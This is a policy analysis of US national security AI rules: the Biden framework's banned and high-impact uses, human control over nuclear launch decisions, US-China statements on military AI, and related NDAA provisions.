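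| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Repeated existing law |
| Disadvantage people for their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | "unlawfully" | Repeated existing law |
| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotions | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | New ban with an open exception |
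| Infer religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data | "relying solely on" | New ban |
| Decide a person's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country | "final determination" | New ban |
| Estimate civilian casualties and damage before a strike | "without" testing and trained oversight | Conditions on a permitted use |
| Issue reports or intelligence analysis based only on AI | "without sufficient warnings" | A condition on a permitted use |
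| Remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear weapons | "critical to" | Restated existing policy |

### Intent and purpose

All nine bans applied only to AI used "with the intent or purpose to" do the forbidden thing. The ban on discrimination would therefore not have covered a classified watchlist tool that wrongly flagged Muslim travellers twice as often as other travellers, if the agency had not intended to disadvantage anyone for their religion. Other parts of the framework might have covered it, such as the bias checks on high-impact uses. The general duty to obey the law also applied regardless of intent, so an agency whose tool discriminated illegally by accident would still have breached the framework.

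The case is less clear if the agency learns of the disparity and keeps using the tool. Knowing that a tool has an effect is different from using it to produce that effect, but an agency that ignores the problem for years starts to look as if it wants the result. The White House gave no guidance on when knowing about a disparity would amount to intending it.

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, argues that the test should be whether a technology may result in unlawful discrimination, regardless of intent. He makes this argument about American policy on bias in military AI in general, in Just Security's collection of expert reactions, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*.

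### Bans that repeated the law

The word "unlawfully" limited the bans on suppressing speech, restricting access to a lawyer and discriminating. They therefore forbade only what was already illegal.

The word "unlawfully" did have a purpose. Former intelligence officers who write memoirs generally have to let their agency check the manuscript for secrets. An AI tool that marks classified passages burdens the author's speech, but the agency could use it because the review itself is lawful. The armed forces can also lawfully turn down a recruit whose disability would make combat service dangerous. Without the qualifier, the framework might have barred the use of AI for both tasks.

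The qualifier was less helpful where the law is unclear. Suppose officials use AI to find posts criticising a war and then ask a social media company to remove them. Courts distinguish between persuading a company and coercing it, so whether the request is lawful depends on how much pressure the officials applied. The framework gave officials no further guidance on this, and in practice their agency's lawyers would have made the first judgement.

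Biden had used stronger wording two years earlier for signals intelligence, the interception of communications. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), or Executive Order 14086, bans collection for the purpose of "suppressing or burdening criticism, dissent, or the free expression of ideas". It also bans collection meant to restrict a right to legal counsel or to disadvantage people because of their race or gender. Like the framework's prohibitions, these bans are defined by purpose, but they do not include the word "unlawfully", so an agency can't escape them by showing that no other law forbids what it did.

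The order applies whether or not an agency uses AI, and it remained in force after Biden left office. In September 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that intelligence agencies had updated their policies to comply with it (PCLOB, 2025). NSPM-11 does not revoke the order, so losing the framework's bans on suppressing speech and discriminating matters less for intercepted communications than for other intelligence work.

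Repeating the law in a short list still had some practical value, because a technician is more likely to read nine bans than First Amendment case law. For high-impact AI, agencies also had to give staff protected ways to report prohibited uses, so a violation might be discovered even if nobody could sue over it.

### The protester and the word "solely"

Because the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights did not include the word "unlawfully", it could cover surveillance that no court had forbidden, but only if the agency acted "based solely on" the exercise of those rights.

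In an invented example, an AI tool on a classified network scores people as possible threats to military bases and flags anyone who scores 60 or more. A woman gets 58 points for attending three peaceful protests outside a base and 4 points for a recent holiday in Turkey. Her total is 62, so analysts start tracking her. The protests account for about 94 per cent of her score, but the tracking is not based solely on them, so the ban, read literally, does not protect her.

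The text is clear in two similar cases. The ban would have applied if the protests alone had been enough for a flag. It would also have applied if the 4 points had come from her membership of an anti-war group, because freedom of association is a protected right too and the agency would have had nothing else against her.

The answer is unclear if the extra data point is trivial, such as her age. A literal reader would count it as a second basis for the tracking, but someone more concerned with the ban's purpose would reply that a fact that makes nobody suspicious is not a basis for tracking. The White House did not say how much the second fact had to contribute. This gap matters more for AI than for a human officer, because a model may combine hundreds of inputs and rarely bases a score on just one.

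Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center called most of the prohibitions "very narrowly scoped" and used this ban as her example. She wrote in Just Security that agencies can typically point to some factor besides speech. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised the same objection in Just Security, based on the intelligence work of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He wrote that agencies easily get around such restrictions by citing an additional basis, "however vague or unfounded". Both relied on how agencies had treated earlier limits, because the framework had only just come out.

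They are right about the weakness, but deleting "solely" would create another problem. Suppose a man praises a terrorist group online, which is often protected speech, and then buys detonators. If analysts could not base tracking even partly on speech, they might have to ignore the posts that explain why the purchase is alarming. A better rule would allow tracking only when the other facts justified it by themselves. Under that rule, the detonator purchase would be enough but the holiday in Turkey would not.

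The ban also had a geographical limit, because it covered only rights protected by the Constitution and applicable US law, which a foreigner protesting in another country generally does not have. An agency could probably have tracked that person for protesting without breaking this ban.

### Emotions, faces and immigration decisions

The bans on reading emotions, inferring identity from biometrics and making final immigration decisions went furthest beyond existing law. NSPM-11's public text has no equivalent bans.

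The emotion ban seemed broad at first. It covered any attempt to detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, which could include their face, voice, heart rate or text messages. An analyst would have needed an exception to ask a chatbot whether a foreign general sounded frightened in an intercepted call.

The framework allowed an exception for "a lawful and justified reason" and gave one example, supporting the health of government staff who had consented. An Air Force programme that looked for signs of depression in pilots who had volunteered would have qualified. It is less clear whether the analyst's request would have. Knowing that a general is frightened might help prevent a war, but he has not consented and the tool is not there for his health. The request would have failed if officials read the example as a guide to what else was allowed, but if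 they read it as just one example, almost any useful and legal purpose might have counted as justified.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also noticed the exception. He was still encouraged that the list included emotion detection, and he called having prohibited uses at all a positive sign.

The biometric ban was clearer. An agency could not run photographs from a demonstration through software that guessed people's religion or politics from their faces. But the ban did not cover face recognition, which identifies a person. If the software matched a face to a name and an analyst then found the person's religion in a file, the agency would not have relied "solely on biometrics data". Software that used a surname along with the face might also have avoided the ban, although a surname can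 be a strong clue to ethnicity. The list of protected traits also left out age and national origin, which appear in other federal rules on discrimination.

The immigration ban covered approvals as well as refusals. For example, AI would make the final decision on entry if an airport gate running on a national security system admitted a foreign traveller after a face match, with no officer involved. Toomey listed this ban among those that dealt with dangerous uses of AI.

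The ban is harder to apply when an official almost always follows a tool's advice. Suppose a classified vetting tool scores asylum applicants, and the officer who signs the decisions follows the score 98 times out of 100. The officer still decides each case, so the tool does not literally make a "final determination". But the ban also includes the word "adjudicate", and a critic could argue that the tool adjudicates the claims in practice.

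The rest of the framework supports the narrower reading. The high-impact list included AI that "controls or significantly influences" immigration decisions, and agencies could use high-impact AI if they followed the safeguards. If AI could control an outcome and still be allowed, the ban probably applied only when no person made the decision. The intent requirement also supports this reading, because an agency that intended its officers to use their own judgment did not clearly break the ban if they stopped doing so.

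The officer's 98 per cent agreement with the tool does not prove that she approves its results without checking them, since the tool may be accurate or most of the claims may be easy. It would be more useful to know whether she sees the evidence behind each score and whether she catches errors that supervisors plant in test cases. The safeguards required agencies to reduce overreliance on AI, but the framework had no standard for telling a real review from a formality.

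### Casualty estimates and AI-written reports

The framework listed its rules on AI casualty estimates and AI-written reports among the bans, but these rules allowed both uses under certain conditions. Breaking Defense interpreted the rules this way in October 2024, reporting that AI casualty estimates required rigorous testing and human oversight.

Before using force, military planners estimate how many civilians an attack may kill and what else it may destroy. The framework let them use AI for this, including to identify noncombatants, only if they tested the system rigorously within its "well-defined uses" and throughout its life. Trained people responsible for the estimates also had to oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

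Under these conditions, a unit could not test a tool on vehicles in open desert and then use it on blocks of flats, because it was not tested for that use. It also could not install a major update and rely on last year's test results, or leave the review to someone without training.

Suppose the tool has passed its tests, and a trained officer approves its estimate of three civilian deaths after eight seconds. The White House set no minimum review time. Eight seconds might be enough if she had watched the building all morning and the tool only updated a figure she already knew. If she saw only the figure, it's hard to see what judgement she exercised. Urgency also matters, because troops under fire may not have a minute for review, while the planners of next week's strike do. The word "appropriate" allowed for these differences, but it also let a commander decide afterwards that whatever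 review took place was enough.

The condition applied to estimating the harm from a strike, and the list did not generally ban AI from proposing the target. The day before the release, a reporter pressed officials on this, noting that the military was already using AI targeting through Maven to support strikes in the Middle East. According to the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), the officials cited the framework's safeguards, the Political Declaration and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They did not commit to banning autonomous weapons.

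An agency could circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs only if it warned readers clearly enough for them to recognise this. A plain statement on the first page would probably have met this requirement, but a code that only technicians understood would not have.

The word "solely" again causes difficulty. Suppose AI summarises 400 intercepted messages and an analyst who has not read them rewrites the opening paragraph. If she only improves the grammar, the report still needs a warning. But if she adds something she knows from another source, it is no longer based solely on AI, so the agency can drop the warning even if AI produced 95 per cent of the analysis. The reader, who may be about to act on the report, cannot tell how much of it a person checked.

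The phrase "intent or purpose" also fits these two rules badly. An agency might intend to publish a report but forget the warning. On a strict reading, it broke the rule only if it meant to leave the warning out. The grammar also allows the intent to apply only to publishing, with the warning as a plain requirement. That reading makes more sense, because otherwise carelessness would be an excuse.

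### Whether the bans should have been stricter

In a July 2024 letter, before the White House finished the memorandum, civil society groups called on officials to identify uses of AI "so dangerous that they must be banned outright" (Brennan Center, 2024). They also warned against loopholes for national security systems.

The ACLU thought the policy as a whole was too weak, despite its list of bans. In a press release quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, it complained of "few substantive safeguards" and said the policy mostly let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce the risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has campaigned against government use of biometric surveillance, focused on oversight. Its *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) noted the prohibited uses without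 discussing their qualifiers, and criticised the lack of clear independent checks on agencies. EPIC gave the prohibitions more weight after they were removed, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) counts them among the protections that NSPM-11 failed to replace.

Biden's officials presented the bans as modest. On the press call, one described them as "not surprising" and, like Sullivan, argued that clear rules would speed up adoption. Sullivan called the bans a commitment to refrain from uses that "depart from our nation's core values". On this view, a few firm limits protect rights and also make clear to officials that they may pursue all other uses, subject to the safeguards.

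Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute worried more about excessive limits. He wrote in Just Security that China and other competitors would not respect American guardrails, and that officials should keep reviewing the prohibited and high-impact categories to avoid unduly limiting security uses. His argument is strongest for tools whose benefits nobody can predict yet, and weaker for something like guessing a person's religion from a photograph, where an agency that copied a less scrupulous rival might gain only false leads.

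Officials argued for clear rules, but some of their own wording was unclear. Although the biometric ban was fairly easy to understand, the analyst with the intercepted call and the officer with eight seconds could not tell what was off limits, because the words "justified" and "appropriate" left the decision to them or their superiors. Some flexibility was unavoidable in combat, but the White House could have published worked examples, as regulators often do, without making any lawful mission harder.

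### Bans that departments could add

Department heads had to add prohibited uses "as needed" for their own organisations, after considering the risky uses listed in M-24-10. They had to keep public, unclassified lists of their additions and send them to the National Security Adviser. A list could have a classified annex. Because additions were required only "as needed", a department without a public list may still have complied.

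The closest thing to a published addition came from DHS in mid-January 2025. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the department forbade its staff to:

- rely on AI as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, or for refusing government benefits;
- make or support decisions with AI based on unlawful or improper consideration of traits such as race, religion, age, emotional state or predicted behaviour;
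- improperly profile, target or discriminate against people on the same grounds;
- use AI for unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance or tracking;
- share the department's data or AI outputs with outsiders for uses that break the law or government policy;
- use AI in any other way that breaks the law or government policy.

DHS went further than the White House in places. Its ban on "improper" profiling could cover legal conduct, and its ban on using AI to "support" a decision on improper grounds applied regardless of who made the final decision. The protester with 58 points would have had a better argument under these rules, although "improper" is vague. But the rule against using AI as the sole basis for enforcement had the same weakness as the framework's ban on tracking.

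The DHS directive covered the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, according to CDO Magazine. But FedScoop describes it as the successor to an August 2023 policy statement, so DHS may not have meant it as an addition under the framework.

Two days after the DHS announcement, the Director of National Intelligence issued a broader rule for the Intelligence Community, *ICD 505* (dated 17 January 2025 in the Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives). It prohibits "unlawful discriminatory bias" in the community's AI. The prohibition covers only unlawful bias, but unlike the framework's ban on discrimination, it does not mention intent, so it could apply to the watchlist tool that nobody designed to single out Muslims.

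The Pentagon appears not to have published any additions. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD 2024* (2024) reported that the department was developing guidance on the minimum risk management practices in M-24-10 and the memorandum. Those practices are safeguards for permitted uses. NSPM-11 directs agencies to align their AI policies with the new rules once they are issued, but its public text does not require agencies to consider further bans or publish any they adopt.

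## Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons

In the last of the framework's nine bans, the White House forbade agencies to use AI to "remove" the human in the loop from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. A human in the loop is someone who must act before a process can continue. Few people want a machine to launch nuclear weapons, so the part about executing decisions was uncontroversial. The part about informing them was more difficult, because AI can shape what a president believes about an attack without controlling any weapon. The ban lapsed on 5 June 2026, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

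### Where the wording came from

The ban came almost word for word from the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), its public statement of nuclear policy. The review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for these actions "in all cases".

That promise was broader than the later ban. It applied to any kind of automation, including an ordinary computer program or a timer, while the framework covered only AI. It also applied regardless of motive, unlike the framework's bans. If officers gradually stopped checking an AI tool's warnings, the Pentagon would arguably have broken its 2022 promise but might not have broken the 2024 ban, because nobody had set out to remove the officers. The framework's advantage was that it gave agencies an order, whereas in a posture review the government mainly tells the public, allies and enemies what it intends to do.

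The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in July 2022, three months before the Pentagon published its posture review. In a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they said that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. "Control" implies more than "in the loop", since a person can be in the loop merely by passing on a message. Russia and China, the other two nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, did not join.

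### The chain from sensor to launch

The table shows the stages of a decision to respond to a missile attack. The White House published no guidance on the ban, so the last column gives the most natural reading of it.

| Step | What happens | What AI might do | Whether the ban applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track the missiles | Filter out fires, sunlight and other false signals | Probably not where software already did this alone, since there was no human to remove |
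| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, and how large it is | Combine the data and estimate the probability of an attack | Yes, if AI replaced the officers' judgement |
| Advice | Commanders and advisers brief the President on the options | Draft options, rank them and predict the enemy's response | Yes, if AI replaced the advisers; not if it only helped them |
| Order | The President chooses and proves his identity with a code | Choose an option | Only by implication |
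| Transmission | A command centre sends a coded order to the crews | Check that the order is genuine and route it | Yes, if it removed a person from a critical step |
| Launch | Crews verify the order and fire | Fire on receiving a valid order | Yes |

The entry for the President's order reflects the White House's wording. The ban refers to actions that inform and execute "decisions by the President", which assumes that the President makes the decision. It therefore protects the steps before and after the decision more explicitly than the decision itself, though nobody could sensibly have read it as letting AI choose in his place.

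The ban also depended on the word "critical", which the framework did not define. Translating an intercepted message might be critical in one crisis but not in another. The word "remove" was a separate problem because it made existing practice the baseline. If an agency added an AI tool at a point where no person had worked before, it would not be removing anyone, even if the President came to rely on the tool.

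Much of the planning for a nuclear strike happens long before a crisis. According to the Department of Defense, the President approves guidance on using nuclear weapons, and the Secretary of Defense reviews and approves the plans. If planners used AI to select targets, it would shape the options available to a later president. The ban might have covered this use as part of informing a decision, but it is unclear whether one of many tools used in peacetime planning was "critical" to a choice made years later.

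The ban covered ending nuclear use as well as starting it. An AI system that halted further strikes when it judged that the enemy had surrendered would have broken the rule if it removed a person from that step. Stopping carries risks too, even if it seems safer than firing. A false report of surrender could leave a country exposed, and an enemy could try to trick the system into producing one.

### A human who decides and a human who depends

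Suppose an AI system shows the President a 97 per cent chance that 100 missiles are on their way, along with three ranked responses. If he picks one, a human has made the decision, but he has relied on the system for both the facts and the choices. He has only minutes to question them, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the steps before his decision use up part of that time.

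The framework covered the informing stage, which kept other people between the AI and the President. That helps only if those people have information the AI lacks or can see why it might be wrong. An officer in the loop adds nothing to the AI's assessment by reading the 97 per cent figure off a screen and repeating it over the phone.

This is the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In the best-known nuclear case, an officer resisted it. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The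 satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

Petrov had other evidence, a reason to doubt the computer and a chance to report his doubts. A more trusting officer would also have been a human in the loop, but could have passed the warning up the chain of command.

A hypothetical warning system shows why his doubt was reasonable. It detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, false alarms will outnumber true ones by about 100 to 1, so an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. The sensor data are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the political situation,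 which an experienced officer may have and a warning system may lack.

A second sensor with the same error rates makes a large difference if it is independent. If both report an attack on an ordinary day, the probability that the attack is real rises from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. But if one AI model interprets the data from both, a single flaw could cause both alarms, and the second would add little evidence. A military that used the same model throughout its warning network could therefore lose much of the protection that separate satellites and radars provide, even if it kept every officer in place.

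There is still a good argument for using AI in warning systems. A better program might have recognised the sunlight in 1983 and spared Petrov the decision. Faster analysis could also give a president more time to think. But these models are hard to test reliably because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers have to train and evaluate them on missile tests and simulations, and can't be sure how they would perform in a real attack.

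The framework also required agencies to guard against overreliance on high-impact AI, a category that would probably have included a nuclear warning tool. A more important protection is the ability to wait. In 2022 the Department of Defense stated that the United States could launch its weapons during an incoming attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike and respond afterwards. It expected the most plausible scenarios to allow time for "full deliberation". If that is right, a president doesn't have to act on a warning he cannot check, and the case for giving AI a larger role to save time is weaker.

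### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Lima on 16 November 2024, 23 days after signing the memorandum. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but the sentences before and after it do. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary "echoed this point" about human control.

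The statement covered much less than the American rule. It applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, not to the warning and advice before it or the transmission and launch after it. A country could hand its whole early-warning system to AI and still comply if a leader made the final choice. The leaders did not define "control", so a president who picked from three AI-ranked options might meet the standard.

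There was no provision for verification, and designing one would be difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could install new software the day after they left. Neither country is likely to let the other examine the systems that carry its nuclear orders.

China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). For months beforehand, Beijing had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted. It had suspended such talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and has long argued that the United States and Russia, which have far more warheads, should make cuts before expecting China to accept limits. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a declaration from a military AI summit in Seoul that included similar language on nuclear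 weapons. These objections were mostly about Taiwan and the terms of arms control, so they don't show that China wanted to automate its weapons.

An American official in Lima called the agreement "an important step forward", according to an American Presidency Project transcript. That view has some support, since the agreement gave officials in both countries a sentence to quote if a colleague later proposed more automation, and it kept one nuclear subject open for discussion while China was avoiding most others. GZERO Media called it "a big victory" for Biden. A year and a half later, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that the agreement's greatest value may have been to show that major powers could agree on the subject at all.

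Sceptics can quote Sullivan, who said that the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). If so, the agreement did not require either leader to change his plans or his country's existing systems. Biden also had only two months left in office.

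The sceptics are right that the promise requires little of governments now, but it could become harder to keep. If faster missiles or better submarine tracking made one side fear losing its weapons in a first strike, that side might find automated retaliation attractive. Governments find it easier to agree on a limit before that happens. Russia's absence is a more serious weakness, because Russia has the other very large arsenal and the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to make retaliation possible if its leaders were killed.

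### Congress writes a policy

In December 2024 Biden signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year to set defence policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things that AI might compromise: how the weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision.

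This last principle means that someone must act, such as by turning a key, before a weapon can fire. An order that took effect unless someone stopped it would not meet that standard. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described this as a policy that Biden and Xi had also agreed on in Lima, but their agreement concerned who makes the decision, while Congress dealt mainly with what happens after the President has made it.

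Neither covers the warning stage. Congress listed early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning among the areas where AI might help, but added that officials should take "particular care" to ensure that AI did not make nuclear forces easier to compromise.

The provision in the FY2025 NDAA uses the word "should", and Congress included no penalty, reporting duty or definition of a human action. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, overstates its strength by presenting it as a guarantee that the final decision will remain under human control. But because the principle is now in a statute, a president cannot repeal it alone, the way Trump repealed the framework.

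The next year's defence act became law on 18 December 2025 (Federation of American Scientists, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*). None of the AI provisions discussed in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) deals with nuclear use. The closest concerns a Pentagon committee on advanced AI. By 31 January 2027, the committee must send Congress a strategy that includes guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". Basumallik and colleagues warn that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and may treat the work as a formality.

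### A stricter ban in the 2027 defence bill

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed banning three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating a nuclear weapon. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". By this reasoning, the ban should stand even if AI became better than people at judging an attack. One reason to agree is that voters and courts can hold a president, but not a machine, responsible for a nuclear strike.

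The Senate Armed Services Committee took up a similar ban in June. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. This time the committee's Republican majority accepted it as part of a wider set of military AI rules drafted mostly by Democrats.

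The Senate ban would be firmer than any earlier measure because it would be a statutory prohibition, whereas section 1638 only states a policy. It would also be narrower than the framework, because it would cover the decision to launch but not the use of AI to inform it. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets. An officer could therefore let AI assess the warning, choose the targets and draft the options, as long as a person decided to launch.

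It would be hard to write a much broader law without causing problems. A ban on all AI that informs a nuclear decision might cover weather forecasts, translation and software that cleans up radar signals. Congress could instead require independent sources of warning, or tests of whether officers catch errors planted in an AI system's output, but the Senate draft's general testing rules for military AI do not appear to require either.

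The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by 15 October, but the Senate version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate version by its bill number, S. 4784. The ban will become law only if it survives negotiations between the two chambers and Trump signs the resulting bill.

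### What commanders and the Trump administration have said

General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, set out the military's view in October 2024. He wanted AI to help commanders handle more information and act faster, but said it must never make decisions for them. Commanders could still easily come to depend on AI in the way described above, because a commander who wants faster analysis also wants to spend less time checking it.

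The Pentagon has said it already observes the limits in Slotkin's bill, according to the news site Newswav. But in the statement Newswav quotes, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell mentions mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not nuclear launch. His statement is a reassuring sign of general intent but weak evidence of nuclear policy.

NSPM-11 comes closest to addressing human control over nuclear weapons in its discussion of command. It promises to safeguard the "constitutional chain of command" and defines a chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which excludes AI systems as commanders. It also requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it. These rules weigh against allowing an AI system to launch nuclear weapons on its own authority. However, they don't require a person at each critical step, and correcting a system after it has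 launched a missile would be too late.

### Talks with China in 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House suggested that he and Xi reaffirm the Lima statement, set up a hotline for AI emergencies, and discuss how AI errors might escalate a conflict. That discussion would have covered the warning stage, which Biden and Xi had left out.

AsiaNews (2026) reported that the summit produced no concrete AI agreement. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response", but China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

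Xi visited Washington in September and called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two did agree to create a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The channel could help in a false alarm if officials could use it to reach each other within minutes, but it would help much less if it consisted only of scheduled meetings.

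Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

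Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers major military actions, which include nuclear strikes but also conventional war. It is also looser, because Biden and Xi spoke of human control, whereas Bessent said that humans should be "involved" in decisions that AI "makes", which could describe a person who only watches. He was speaking in a television interview, though, so his exact wording may not be significant. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

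### What binds the United States in December 2026

Section 1638 is the strongest public rule still in force. It legally commits the United States to requiring human action to carry out a nuclear order, but Congress provided no way to enforce it and did not extend it to warning or advice.

The promise in the Pentagon's 2022 posture review is broader but weaker. Trump's order, NSPM-11, rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance". The review came out two years before the memorandum and was not part of that guidance, so the order did not cancel it. But the review stated the Biden administration's policy, and Trump can depart from it without asking Congress or telling the public. The promise to Britain and France and the understandings with Xi are political commitments, which no court would enforce.

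Existing military procedures probably restrain officials more than any of these texts. The Department of Defense describes "multiple layers of control" over land-based missiles, with procedural and technical safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. To automate a launch, the Pentagon would have to redesign equipment and retrain crews, which would take years and require money from Congress. It could add AI to warning and planning much more quietly, through successive software updates. No public rule now requires a human in the loop for those uses, though the classified annex that Trump ordered for NSPM-11, due on 3 September 2026, may include such a rule.

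## High-impact uses and the safeguards they required

The White House framework placed "high-impact" AI between the nine banned uses and ordinary office work. An agency could use AI to help decide whether a traveller was a terrorist, for example, but first it had to weigh the risks, test the tool and train its operators. A Chief AI Officer could waive any of these minimum practices for up to a year, and critics questioned how effective the rule would be with that exception.

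The category and its safeguards lapsed on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 requires "rigorous" testing in general terms, but EPIC points out that it has no comparable list of risky uses or minimum practices. The White House ordered a new governance policy by 3 September 2026, but no public version appears to have come out by early December.

### What counted as high-impact

An AI use counted as high-impact if it met a general definition or appeared on a list. The definition covered AI whose output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to people's rights, privacy or safety, to national security, or to democratic values and international norms. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against this definition.

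Because the definition refers to "a principal basis," a decision can have more than one. Suppose an agency opens an investigation because of an informant's tip, a bank record and an AI risk score, and gives them equal weight. The definition probably covers the score, but probably not software that only sorted the bank records by date. An AI summary of a 300-page file is harder to classify. The summary recommends nothing, but an officer who reads only the summary is relying on AI for everything she knows about the case.

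For listed activities the threshold was lower. The White House presumed that AI was high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of these:

- identifying or tracking people in real time, "based solely on biometrics", for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry to the country or constitutional rights;
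- determining someone's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the United States;
- the activities in Appendix I of OMB's M-24-10, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration;
- designing, developing, testing, managing or disposing of sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and systems that someone might unintentionally make "weaponizable";
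- running malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in risky ways, spread by itself, or damage critical infrastructure;
- using AI as the only means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis.

The general definition could cover uses that fell outside the list. For example, a system that tracked a man by his face and his phone signal would not rely "solely" on biometrics, so the first entry would not cover it. But the definition would still apply if soldiers detained him mainly because of the system's output. The bans had no similar general definition, so an agency that avoided a ban because of a qualifying word faced no second test under that ban.

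The entry on hazardous materials covered more than weapons programmes. Some pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents, so a defence laboratory that used AI to design a safer pesticide might have had to apply the safeguards. The entry also covered chemical and biological data, which could include records of how mutations change a virus.

The entry on malicious software covered the government's own cyber operations. An agency might want a program that enters an enemy's network, rewrites itself to avoid detection and copies itself to other machines. Such a program could keep spreading, perhaps to a hospital in a neutral country. The framework permitted this software if the agency followed the minimum practices.

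Appendix I added a long list of civilian uses. The law firm Covington (2024) describes them as uses that might affect safety, but Young also included uses that might affect people's rights. In Just Security (2024), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center gives face recognition and social media monitoring as examples. Civil liberties groups were most concerned about these uses.

The word "presumed" suggests that an agency could show that a listed use was not high-impact. Under M-24-10, a Chief AI Officer could do this only with a documented risk assessment and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The framework had no such procedure, so it was unclear whether an agency could set the presumption aside or, if it did, whether it had to tell anyone outside the agency.

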